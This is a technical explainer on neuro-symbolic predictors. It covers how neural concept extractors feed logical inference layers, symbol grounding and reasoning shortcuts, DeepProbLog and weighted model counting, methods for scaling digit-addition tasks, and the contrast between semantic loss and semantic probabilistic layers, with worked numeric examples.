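# How Neural Concept Extractors and Symbolic Inference Layers Divide the Work in Neuro-Symbolic Predictors

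## What a neuro-symbolic predictor is

A neuro-symbolic predictor is a machine-learning model with two modules. A neural network takes in a raw input, such as a photograph, and estimates which properties from a fixed, named list are present in it. An inference layer then derives the model's answer from those properties, using logical rules written before training. This design aims to keep the pattern recognition of neural networks while making the answers comply with known constraints, such as traffic law. Neuro-symbolic AI also includes systems that complete databases of facts or learn their own rules, but researchers have mainly focused on predictors when studying whether the properties a network learns to detect are the ones their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) surveys that work, and the definitions below largely follow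 it.

### The two modules

Suppose a car has a camera behind its windscreen. The *input* is one image from that camera, represented as a list of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. The *label* is the output that engineers train and score the model on, in this case "stop" or "go". The *concepts* come between the input and the label, and are discrete, named properties of the scene. This example has two concepts, "there is a red light" and "there is a pedestrian", each of which is true or false for a given image.

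A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. During training, an algorithm measures the difference between the function's output and the desired output as a single number, the loss, and changes every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over thousands of examples. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the network is the *concept extractor*, and it outputs a probability for each concept. For one image, these might be 0.9 for the red light and 0.2 for the pedestrian.

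The *prior knowledge*, written K, is a logical formula that fixes which combinations of concepts and labels are allowed. For the car it is "stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian", or in symbols:

(red ∨ pedestrian) ⇔ stop

Here ∨ means "or", including the case of both, and ⇔ means "if and only if". A *truth assignment* sets every statement in the formula to true or false, so three statements allow eight assignments. An assignment *satisfies* the formula if it makes the formula true, and violates it otherwise. The assignment with "red light" true, "pedestrian" false and "stop" true satisfies K, but the same assignment with "stop" false violates it. Four of the eight assignments satisfy K, one for each combination of values of the two concepts, so under K those values determine the label.

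Some rules are looser. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, use the example that a green light and a clear road imply moving forward. This one-way implication excludes only one of eight assignments, where the light is green, the road is clear and the car doesn't move. If the light is not green, the rule permits both moving and standing still.

The inference layer has to apply K to probabilities, since the extractor never delivers a settled list of facts. Suppose the two concepts are independent given the image, so that the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities. The image above then yields four possible scenes:

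| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label under K |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The three "stop" rows add up to 0.92. A quicker way to get this number is to note that the car may go only if both concepts are false, so the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. DeepProbLog, the subject of the next section, performs this kind of exact sum for much larger formulas. Other designs replace the sum with fuzzy logic or use the rule only during training, and they can produce a different output from the same 0.9 and 0.2. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, stress that assuming independence is a modelling choice that the field as a whole does not require. The assumption is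 very common, though, and has its own drawbacks.

### Why the rules refer to concepts, and why nobody annotates them

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, discuss a car that must slow down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. A formula for this rule over pixels would have to capture every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. It would already contain a stop-sign detector, so anyone able to write it would not need machine learning. Once a trained network detects the signs, the rule fits on one line: if the detector outputs "yes", the controller must output "decelerate". The paper is about proving properties of trained networks, but the same argument applies to prediction. The neural module handles what people cannot specify exactly, here the appearance of a stop sign, and the symbolic module applies the rule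 they can write down.

A domain expert usually writes the rules by translating regulations or common knowledge into formulas. For most of what follows, we assume that K is given and correct.

A training example normally consists of an input and its label, with no information about the concepts, mostly because annotating concepts takes much more work. A label for the dashcam image is one word, whereas a full annotation requires somebody to answer a separate question for every concept. For a task with 21 concepts and 16,000 training images, the size of the driving task described below, that comes to 336,000 answers. The concepts therefore remain *latent*, meaning that training never compares the extractor's probabilities with the true values. Only the label and the rule constrain those probabilities.

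How much the label and K constrain the concepts varies from image to image. If an image is labelled "go", K leaves one possibility, no red light and no pedestrian. If it is labelled "stop", K leaves three possibilities (a red light, a pedestrian, or both), and the training signal doesn't favour the true one.

### Two recurring tasks

Most of the research returns to a handful of tasks, two of them especially.

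In MNIST-Addition, the input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the label is the sum of the two digits. The concepts are the digits themselves, and K is ordinary addition. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, trained a digit reader in this way without ever telling it which digit any image showed. It saw, say, a 3 and a 5 together with the number 8, and had to work out from thousands of such pairs what each shape stood for. The task is artificial, which is also its attraction. The rule is beyond dispute, and since MNIST comes with the true digits, anyone can check afterwards what the network has learned. (Numbers are no obstacle to a formula made of true-or-false statements: "the left digit is 4" is such a statement, and ten of them describe one digit.)

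The stop-or-go example above is a much simplified version of the driving task, BDD-OIA. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, built the dataset from a larger archive of dashcam video. They kept 22,924 five-second clips of busy scenes, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowd workers marked which of four actions were possible (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and which of 21 explanations applied, such as a green light or a solid line on the left. More than one action can be right for the same scene.

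Xu and colleagues trained their own network on the actions and the explanations together. Neuro-symbolic researchers instead treat the 21 explanations as concepts and connect them to the actions through rules. They can then train on the actions alone and keep the explanation annotations for checking. The rules are more complex than the one in the running example. In the version that *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) documents, the rule for turning left requires at least one of three grounds for turning, such as a left-turn lane, and none of three things that prevent it, such as an obstacle. A later section reports how badly the concepts can go wrong under such rules while the actions stay right.

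### Symbol grounding

The link between a symbol in the rules and what it stands for in the input is its *grounding*. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet, 2026) traces AI back to two traditions, a symbolic one that manipulated explicit representations and a neural one that learned from examples. The symbolic tradition struggled from early on with how symbols relate to the world, a question that psychologist Stevan Harnad later named. A computer program manipulates symbols according to their shape, and the symbols have meaning only for the people who read them. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares this to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols and never to the things they stand for.

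Harnad proposed a hybrid solution. Neural networks would learn to connect elementary names such as "horse" and "stripes" to sensory input, and a symbolic system could then combine those names to define new ones. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes and reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes can identify a zebra at first sight.

This sounds a good deal like a neuro-symbolic predictor, but there are two differences, and both matter here. Harnad's hybrid has no separate symbolic module, because its symbols grow out of perception from the bottom up. In a predictor the symbols come first: an expert writes "pedestrian" into a formula before the network has processed a single image. And the networks in Harnad's sketch learn from feedback that includes the correct names, whereas a predictor usually gets feedback on the label only. The word "pedestrian" in K is therefore a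 hope about what the extractor will learn to detect. Readers are likely to overlook this, as Marconato and colleagues point out, since in ordinary logic programming a symbol means what the programmer intended. (In work on language models, "grounding" often refers to something looser, such as attaching retrieved documents or citations to an answer. That sense plays no part here.)

A *reasoning shortcut* is a mapping from inputs to concepts that differs from the intended one but still produces the right label on all the training data. An extractor that classifies every pedestrian as a red light is an example, because under K both lead to "stop".

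The running example shows why training cannot correct such an error. If an extractor swaps the two concepts, it outputs 0.2 for the red light and 0.9 for the pedestrian. The probability of "stop" is still 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92, so the loss is exactly the same, even if the training set contains every combination of lights and pedestrians. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines these shortcuts and gives a way to count how many a task permits.

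### Four promised benefits

Advocates of neuro-symbolic predictors promise accurate labels, outputs that satisfy the rules, concepts that other systems can reuse, and explanations that people can read. Shortcuts put some of these benefits at much greater risk than others.

A predictor can be accurate without correct grounding, since a shortcut by definition gets the training labels right. The rules can also improve accuracy a great deal. In the digit experiments of Manhaeve and colleagues, the predictor reached 97.2% accuracy on sums after training on 30,000 pairs, against 93.5% for an ordinary neural network that mapped the two images directly to a sum. With only 300 pairs, the averages were 67% and 24%, although the predictor's accuracy varied by about 25 points from run to run. These figures date from 2019 and are now dated. Concerns have also shifted. In late 2026, Marra and colleagues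 named two major challenges, which were shared meaning between the modules and the amount of computation that symbolic inference requires.

It is less clear whether shortcuts preserve obedience to the rules. Marconato and colleagues count it among the benefits that remain, because in most designs the inference layer searches for a label consistent with K and with the concepts the extractor predicts. (Designs that use K only as a penalty during training lose this guarantee, even when the concepts are right.) But the predicted concepts may not match the image. If a pedestrian is standing in the road and the extractor assigns probabilities near zero to both concepts, the layer outputs "go", which satisfies the formula, and the car drives on. Marra and colleagues therefore insist that a guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the symbols carry the meaning the user gave them. A shortcut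 model will still stop when it should on images like those in training, but on other images the guarantee is only as reliable as the extractor's grounding of the concepts.

Whether an extractor can be reused depends entirely on its grounding. When the concepts are right, reuse works well. Manhaeve and colleagues applied a digit reader trained on single-digit sums to two-digit sums without further training and got 93.4% accuracy, close to the 95.2% of a model trained on the longer sums. If the extractor has learned a shortcut, reuse can be dangerous. In a common example from this literature, engineers move the car's extractor into an autonomous ambulance, where a new rule allows driving through red lights in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is in the way. An extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights would send the ambulance towards them, and its performance in the car would not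 have revealed the error.

Likewise, readable explanations depend on grounding. A predictor can show which concept led to "stop", and a passenger can compare that concept with the view through the windscreen. When a pedestrian steps out, the shortcut model correctly stops but wrongly gives a red light as the reason. Even when the concepts are sound, the explanation covers only the step from concepts to label. Explaining how the network arrived at 0.9 for the red light requires other tools.

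## DeepProbLog: adding handwritten digits by summing over concepts

DeepProbLog is a programming language in which a logic program can take its probabilities from a neural network. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) built it on ProbLog, an existing language for logic programs with uncertain facts. To find the probability of a label, DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of every combination of concepts that would produce it, as in the car table in the previous section. That sum determines what the extractor learns and how much computation training needs.

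### From a two-line program to a probability

A ProbLog program combines probabilistic facts with rules that hold without exception. In the standard example, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off an alarm. Mary phones if the alarm rings and she hears it, and she hears it with probability 0.5. ProbLog treats the uncertain facts as independent, so the probability that Mary phones is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14.

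In ProbLog the programmer has to write down each of these numbers or estimate it from data. DeepProbLog adds the *neural predicate*, a statement whose probability is the output of a neural network. For MNIST-Addition, the task of adding two handwritten digits, the whole program takes two lines (with variable names changed here for readability):

```
nn(m_digit, [Img], N, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Img, N).
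addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, N), digit(B, M), Sum is N + M.
```

The first line declares a network, m_digit, that takes an image and returns ten probabilities, one per digit, which add up to one. The second line is the prior knowledge K. The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and", so images A and B add up to Sum if A shows N, B shows M, and Sum equals N + M. The same network processes each image separately. Researchers call an extractor that processes each object separately *disentangled*.

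Now write x for the input, y for the label and c = (c₁, …, cₖ) for a complete list of concept values. DeepProbLog computes

p(y | x) = Σ p(c₁ | x) × … × p(cₖ | x), summing over every c that gives y under K.

Because the concepts are unknown, the formula averages over all their possible values, which statisticians call *marginalisation*. The product inside the sum relies on the concepts being independent given the image, and a later section explains the drawbacks of this assumption.

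Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that only the digits 0, 1 and 2 exist. The network assigns them the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for the first image and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) for the second. Three pairs of digits add up to 2:

| First digit | Second digit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

The probability of the label 2 is therefore 0.39. The same calculation gives 0.02 for the label 0, 0.17 for 1, 0.33 for 3 and 0.09 for 4, so the predictor would output 2.

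### How a label changes the extractor

DeepProbLog trains the network by *maximum likelihood*, adjusting its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the label's probability. If the label is 2, the loss here is −ln 0.39, or about 0.94, and it would fall to zero if the probability reached one.

To reduce the loss, the training algorithm needs its gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. The inference layer computes how the label's probability changes with the network's outputs. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, then uses this result to compute the gradient for the parameters. This works without giving the inference layer access to the network's internals or the network access to the rules.

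The last step of the digit reader is a function called softmax, which turns one raw score per digit, the *logit*, into a probability. Raising one logit raises that digit's probability and lowers all the others. Write p₁(k) for the probability that the first digit is k, p₂ for the same function on the second image, and P for the label's probability. The gradient of ln P with respect to the first image's logit for k is then

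p₁(k) × p₂(2 − k) / P − p₁(k).

The first term is the *posterior*, the probability that the first digit is k once we know that the sum is 2. The second term is the network's own prediction. Training moves the logits by the difference between them:

| First digit | Prediction | Posterior, given the sum 2 | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 / 0.39 = 0.154 | −0.046 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 / 0.39 = 0.769 | +0.269 |
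| 2 | 0.3 | 0.03 / 0.39 = 0.077 | −0.223 |

For the second image, the gradient is (−0.023, +0.169, −0.146), which also favours the digit 1. If we treat the logits as freely adjustable and add these amounts to them, the label's probability rises from 0.39 to 0.46. The share of that probability contributed by the pair 1 + 1 rises from 77% to 86%.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the images really show. If they show a 0 and a 2, the step has lowered the probability of both correct digits. If the extractor had started with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), 82% of the label's probability would have come from 0 + 2, and the same label would have pushed the extractor towards that pair. Among the digit pairs consistent with the label, the layer thus tends to strengthen the one to which the extractor already gives the highest probability.

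The exact condition for a single logit follows from the formula. The logit for k rises if p₂(2 − k), the probability of the digit that would complete the sum, is greater than P. In the first example that holds only for k = 1, since 0.6 is above 0.39 while 0.3 and 0.1 are below it. (The tendency has exceptions. If the network is almost certain of one digit and unsure of the other, a step can slightly lower the first while it raises the second.)

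When the network favours the wrong digits for a sum, other training examples have to correct it. The same handwritten shapes recur in thousands of pairs with different sums, and a sum of 0 is only possible as 0 + 0. Later sections discuss whether such constraints are enough to fix the meaning of every digit, and the idea of using the posterior as a training target. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) proved that this target gives the same gradient when inference is exact.

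### Weighted model counting

The sum over concepts is an instance of a more general problem. Take any logical formula and give each statement in it one weight for being true and another for being false. The weight of a truth assignment is the product of the weights of its parts. *Weighted model counting* adds up the weights of all the assignments that satisfy the formula:

WMC(φ, w) = Σ Π w(l), with the sum over assignments that satisfy φ and the product over the parts l of each assignment.

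The car's 0.92 for "stop" is such a count, where φ is "red light or pedestrian" and the weights for "true" are the extractor's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2. Digits need a small adjustment because exactly one of the ten statements "the left digit is 0", "the left digit is 1" and so on must be true. The usual encoding adds this restriction to the formula, uses the network's probabilities as the weights for "true" and sets every weight for "false" to 1.

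Listing every assignment works for two concepts, but the 21 true-or-false concepts in the driving task have more than two million assignments. Weighted model counting is *#P-complete* (read "sharp-P complete"), meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting the solutions to conditions that are easy to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

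Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that learning is, in general, no easier than counting. Training needs gradients, and the derivative with respect to one concept's probability is the difference between two weighted model counts, one with the concept set to true and one with it set to false. For the red light, this is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Computing exact gradients is therefore as hard as computing exact counts. Training could use rough gradients, but even approximating them with a guaranteed bound on the relative error is intractable in the worst case.

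### Compiling the rule into a circuit

DeepProbLog deals with this by *knowledge compilation*, which rewrites the formula once as a circuit that makes counting easy. The circuit is a network of additions and multiplications whose inputs are the concept probabilities.

The car's rule shows why the rewriting is necessary. Replacing "or" with addition would give 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is not a valid probability, because it counts scenes with both a red light and a pedestrian twice. The compiler therefore first splits the rule into two mutually exclusive cases: a red light, or no red light and a pedestrian. The finished circuit multiplies the probability of no red light, 0.1, by the probability of a pedestrian, 0.2, then adds the result, 0.02, to the probability of a red light, 0.9, to get 0.92.

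This is valid in general when the inputs of every addition are mutually exclusive and the inputs of every multiplication share no concepts. A circuit with both properties gives the weighted model count in a single pass from inputs to output, in time proportional to its size.

The same pass can also compute the gradient if each node stores its derivative along with its value. For the derivative with respect to the red light's probability, the input "red light" has derivative 1, "no red light" has −1 and "pedestrian" has 0. The multiplication has derivative −1 × 0.2 = −0.2, and the addition has 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the number found above. The derivative with respect to the pedestrian's probability is only 0.1. So when the label is "stop", a small increase in the red light's probability raises the probability of the label eight times as much as an equal increase in the pedestrian's. The extractor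 already favoured the red light, and training on the label reinforces this preference, as with the digits.

DeepProbLog first collects the parts of the addition program that matter to the label. If the sum is 1, it discards every digit above 1, since none of them can contribute. It turns what remains into a formula, compiles the formula into a circuit, inserts the network's outputs and evaluates the circuit. Since the circuit's structure depends on the label and not on the images, Manhaeve and colleagues could store 19 circuits, one for each sum from 0 to 18, and reuse them throughout training. Preparing an example took 0.01 seconds on average, and running the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds. In their largest program, a simplified game of poker, preparation took 1.3 seconds.

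Compilation shifts the difficulty of inference to the compilation step, which is itself #P-hard and, for some formulas, produces a circuit exponentially larger than the formula. The method is worthwhile when the circuit is small enough to store and training evaluates it many thousands of times.

### The original digit-addition experiment

The experiment that made the task popular used a small network of about 44,000 parameters, with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by three ordinary layers. Manhaeve and colleagues compared it with purely neural baselines that took both images and chose directly among the 19 possible sums. In the 2018 paper, a baseline that applied the same convolutional layers to each image separately did better than one that received the two images joined together, but both learned more slowly than DeepProbLog and were less accurate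 by the end of training.

The longer 2019 version reports accuracies on 5,000 test pairs. With 3,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog reached 92.2% and the baseline 78.3% (the previous section gives the results for 30,000 and 300 pairs). The gap arises largely because the baseline has to learn the sums of a hundred digit combinations, while DeepProbLog's digit reader only has to tell ten digits apart.

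This was much clearer with two-digit numbers. After training on 15,000 sums, DeepProbLog got 95.2% right and the baseline got 60.9%. With 1,500 sums, DeepProbLog got 87.2% and the baseline got 1.3%. The baseline now had to learn 199 possible answers from very few examples of each. DeepProbLog still had to learn only ten digits, and 1,500 sums gave it 6,000 digit images to learn from.

Manhaeve and colleagues also corrupted the labels of the one-digit task. When they replaced 60% of the sums with random numbers from 0 to 18, DeepProbLog still reached 92.9% accuracy, while the baseline dropped to 52.7%. With 80% random labels, DeepProbLog fell to 46.4%. They then changed the program to allow for random labels, a possibility that a purely neural classifier has no obvious way to represent. This raised accuracy to 73.2%, and the program estimated the share of random labels at 0.803.

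These figures are now out of date, but the task is still used. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) reports 94.2% against DeepProbLog's 92.2% for one-digit sums, using the same network, batch size and number of passes through the data. Because one-digit sums leave so little room for improvement, most recent experiments use longer numbers, where the difficulty is computing the sum over concepts at all.

### The cost of longer numbers

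Two N-digit numbers allow 10²ᴺ combinations of digits, or 100 for one-digit numbers and 100 million for four-digit numbers. Circuits avoid listing the combinations one by one, but they also grow with N. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports circuits with 776 nodes for one-digit addition, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three.

KLay speeds up the evaluation of logic circuits. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train neural networks are fast when they can do many identical operations at once, but logic circuits are irregular, and each node has its own few inputs. KLay sorts the nodes into layers, so that each layer depends only on the one before it, and merges duplicate parts. The GPU can then compute a whole layer at once. One pass through the training data for two-digit addition took 323 seconds with the original DeepProbLog and 1.25 seconds with KLay.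 On a route-planning task whose circuit has 1.1 million nodes, evaluating the circuit and its gradient for 128 examples took 11.5 seconds node by node on an ordinary processor and 1.6 milliseconds with KLay on a GPU. The results are still exact, but KLay needs a compiled circuit, so it can't help with formulas that are too large to compile.

#### Keeping only the best explanations

Scallop, a neuro-symbolic language from 2021, reduces computation by keeping only the *k* most probable explanations of a label. In the example with the digits 0 to 2 and *k* = 1, it would keep 1 + 1 and estimate the label's probability at 0.30 instead of the true 0.39. The posterior for the first digit would become (0, 1, 0) and the gradient (−0.2, +0.5, −0.3). The favoured explanation is reinforced even more strongly than under exact inference, and explanations outside the top *k* get no support from the label.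 If the correct explanation is outside the top *k*, this example cannot help the extractor find it.

The number k also doesn't determine how large the error is, because that depends on how much probability the dropped explanations had. Keeping only k explanations isn't always faster than exact inference either. In the KLay experiments, Scallop with k = 3 took 52 seconds per pass on one-digit addition, while exact DeepProbLog took 242. On two-digit addition, Scallop took 601 seconds and DeepProbLog took 323.

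#### Sampling

Another option is to draw digits at random from the extractor's probabilities, check whether they add up to the label, and estimate the gradient from the draws that do. This rarely works early in training, because an untrained extractor gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. For two four-digit numbers, a random draw then matches the label at most once in 10,000 attempts.

Maene and colleagues compared sampled gradients with exact ones on this task. The sampled gradients were useless for roughly the first 700 training steps, then followed the exact ones closely. They improved because the network had become confident, so one explanation held most of the probability and was usually the one sampled. Sampling therefore becomes reliable only after the extractor has settled on its explanations, which is too late to help it choose among them.

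As a remedy, they proposed using a SAT solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments, to sample only combinations that satisfy the formula. The number of solver calls grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, although each call can require a lot of computation. In their experiments, the existing approximations without guarantees struggled on problems that exact methods could still solve easily.

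#### Training a second network to do the inference

*A-NeSI* (2022) replaces the calculation with neural networks. According to the thesis *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), one network learns to approximate the weighted model count and another the posterior over concepts. The program can compute the right sum for any digits, so it can simulate as many training examples as needed. Once trained, the networks take about the same time however long the numbers are. The method has to assume in advance what kinds of probabilities the digit reader will produce, which the thesis calls a significant limitation. The quality of the approximation also needs checking for every new task.

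#### Searching with bounds

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids building the full formula. Its algorithm fixes one concept at a time and uses an *oracle*, a procedure that checks whether the partial assignment already makes the label certain, makes it impossible or leaves it open. Suppose the label is 63 and the search has fixed the two units digits at 4 and 5. The total must then end in 9, so no choice of tens digits can give 63, and the search rejects all 100 remaining combinations at once. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) describes how to obtain such an oracle from a DeepProbLog program.

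The search can also stop early and return an interval that is certain to contain the exact probability. In the example with label 2, the interval starts as 0 to 1. Suppose the search first examines the cases where the first digit is 1. The pair 1 + 1 raises the lower bound by 0.30, and the pairs 1 + 0 and 1 + 2 reduce the upper bound by 0.20, so the interval becomes 0.30 to 0.80. The cases where the first digit is 0 narrow it to 0.36 to 0.66, and the remaining cases give the exact probability, 0.39. Unlike Scallop's k, the interval's width gives the user direct control over the error.

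Valentin and colleagues trained several systems under similar conditions. The table shows their accuracy on sums of two N-digit numbers and their average reasoning time per training example. "Anytime" is the version of DPNL that stops after a fixed time.

| System | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0%, 0.48 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | timeout |
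| DPNL, anytime | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
| Scallop, top k | 82.6%, 0.02 s | 75.2%, 0.95 s | timeout | timeout |
| A-NeSI, with explanation network | 89.5%, 0.02 s | 77.1%, 0.02 s | 65.8%, 0.03 s | 70.2%, 0.03 s |

Exact search is 16 times faster than DeepProbLog at two digits, but each further digit multiplies its time by more than ten. The anytime version reaches eight digits, but its accuracy there varied by about 26 points between runs, so its lead over A-NeSI is weak evidence that it is more accurate. A-NeSI was also more than 50 times faster. The comparison understates A-NeSI's accuracy at two to four digits, because its developers reached 96.0% for two digits and 92.6% for four with 100 passes through the data.

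#### Using the structure of addition

General-purpose methods struggle with eight digits, but exact inference can handle numbers of any length by working column by column and carrying at most a 1, as schoolchildren do. For the label 63, the units digits must add up to 3 or 13. Ten pairs do so, and adding their probabilities within each case gives two numbers, one for "no carry" and one for "carry". The tens digits must then add up to 6 without a carry or 5 with one, which leaves 13 pairs. The calculation needs 23 pairs of digits instead of 64 complete explanations, and each further column adds at most 20 pairs, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the numbers.

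Several recent systems exploit the structure of addition. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) notes that rewriting the addition program with carries reduces the number of statements whose probabilities it has to compute from 199 to 22 for two-digit numbers. *DeepProofLog* (2025) uses dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer, and matches the accuracy of other exact systems with much less training time. These gains are compatible with #P-hardness, which concerns the worst case, because addition is far from the worst case. But a person or an algorithm still has to find the structure, and many sets of rules have no counterpart to the carry.

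Seibt and colleagues used belief propagation to run exact inference on numbers of up to 100 digits. The algorithm passes probabilities between neighbouring variables, and it is exact here because their connections form no loops. Training by ordinary backpropagation through the inference took 2.2 minutes for four digits, 7.9 minutes for 15 and 36 minutes for 100. Using posteriors as training targets cut the 100-digit time to 8.5 minutes and peak memory from 91 to 36 gigabytes.

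Accuracy nevertheless fell from 92.2% for four-digit numbers to 72.8% for 15-digit numbers and 11.6% for 100-digit numbers with ordinary backpropagation. Inference is exact throughout, so the errors come from the network that reads the digits. A sum is normally right only if the network reads every digit correctly. As *NeSyCat Torch* points out, a network that reads single digits with 99% accuracy can therefore expect to get about 0.99²ᴺ of the sums of two N-digit numbers right, which is 13% for 100-digit numbers. By the same formula, all three accuracies above correspond to a network that reads about 99% of single digits correctly.

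*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) reports the largest problems so far, with sums of up to 1,024 single digits. Its method changes the network's predictions just enough for the most probable values to satisfy the rule, instead of summing over explanations. One pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds for two digits and 240 seconds for 1,024, while A-NeSI needed 996 seconds for 1,024 and DeepProbLog ran out of time at 16. These runs used full supervision, so they don't test whether a system can learn digits from sums alone. They mainly test speed anyway, since a digit classifier with 99.5% accuracy would get all 1,024 digits right in only 0.6% of cases.

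## Semantic loss and semantic probabilistic layers: the same rule as a penalty or as a layer

DeepProbLog applies the rule every time it makes a prediction. The sum over satisfying assignments has two other common uses. Engineers can add it to the training loss to penalise breaking the rule, then discard the rule after training. Or they can build it into the network's last layer, which then gives every forbidden output a probability of zero. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) calls the penalty approach regularisation and the layer approach conditioning.

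The best-known penalty is the *semantic loss*, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017; not the Xu of the driving dataset) introduced in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. The best-known layer is the *semantic probabilistic layer*, which Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. Both papers start from an easier problem than learning hidden concepts. A network has several true-or-false outputs, people have annotated the correct value of each, and a rule specifies which combinations are valid. For a route across a map, each output might indicate whether the route crosses a particular square, and the rule would require the chosen squares to form a connected path.

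### One sum, two uses

Take three outputs, A, B and C, and the rule that exactly one of them is true. Suppose that for some image the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and that these are independent. There are eight possible assignments:

| True outputs | Probability from the network | Obeys the rule? | Probability from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.324 | no | 0 |
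| A | 0.216 | yes | 0.482 |
| B | 0.216 | yes | 0.482 |
| none | 0.144 | no | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.036 | no | 0 |
| A and C | 0.024 | no | 0 |
| B and C | 0.024 | no | 0 |
| C | 0.016 | yes | 0.036 |

The usual way to get an answer from such a network is to count every output above 0.5 as true. That makes both A and B true, which is the most probable assignment but breaks the rule.

The three allowed assignments have a total probability of 0.448. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this total:

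SL(K, p) = −ln Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pᵢ)

The sum runs over the assignments that satisfy K. For each assignment, the left product covers the true outputs and the right product covers the false ones. Here the loss is −ln 0.448 = 0.80, and it would be zero if the network were certain of any allowed assignment, including a wrong one. The training loss is the ordinary loss on the labels plus the semantic loss multiplied by a chosen weight. At test time the network runs alone, with the same threshold of 0.5.

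Xu and colleagues derived this formula from a set of axioms and proved that only the formula and its multiples satisfy them all. Two of its properties matter in practice. Rewriting a rule in an equivalent form never changes the loss, which isn't true of many fuzzy-logic scores. Making a rule stricter never lowers the loss, whatever the network predicts.

The layer keeps the rule and computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x).

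Here q is the network's distribution over complete assignments y, and c is 1 if the assignment satisfies K and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call such a formula a *product of experts* because it multiplies the outputs of two models, so a zero from either one rules out an assignment. The products no longer add up to one, so the layer divides them by their total, the normalising constant Z(x). In the example Z is 0.448, and 0.216 / 0.448 gives the 0.482 in the table. The layer then outputs the most probable allowed assignment. A and B are tied here, but either choice satisfies the rule.

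When the network's outputs are independent, the semantic loss is −ln Z. Both methods compute the same weighted model count, using the compiled circuits described in the previous section.

Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, proved that conditioning on "exactly one" gives the softmax function, which the digit reader in DeepProbLog already uses. Softmax divides each output's odds by the sum of all the odds. The odds here are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.11, and 1.5 / 3.11 is again 0.482. A semantic probabilistic layer applies the same conditioning to any rule that compiles into a manageable circuit.

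It also lets the network's distribution q be richer than a list of independent probabilities. In one version, q is a weighted mixture of several independent predictions. In another, the network sets weights inside the rule's compiled circuit, and so learns which allowed assignments are likely for a given input.

### What the network learns from each

Suppose the correct answer in the example is A alone. Without any rule, the loss is −ln 0.216 = 1.53. The semantic loss, with a weight of 1, adds 0.80, whereas the layer subtracts 0.80, giving −ln 0.482 = 0.73. The penalty therefore pushes the network's raw predictions towards the rule. The layer does not, because it makes the final predictions satisfy the rule anyway.

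The raw predictions under a well-trained layer can be badly wrong. If they are 0.999, 0.9 and 0.1, the layer gives A a probability of 0.99 and the loss is almost zero. Without the layer, the same network would predict both A and B, and its semantic loss would be 2.4.

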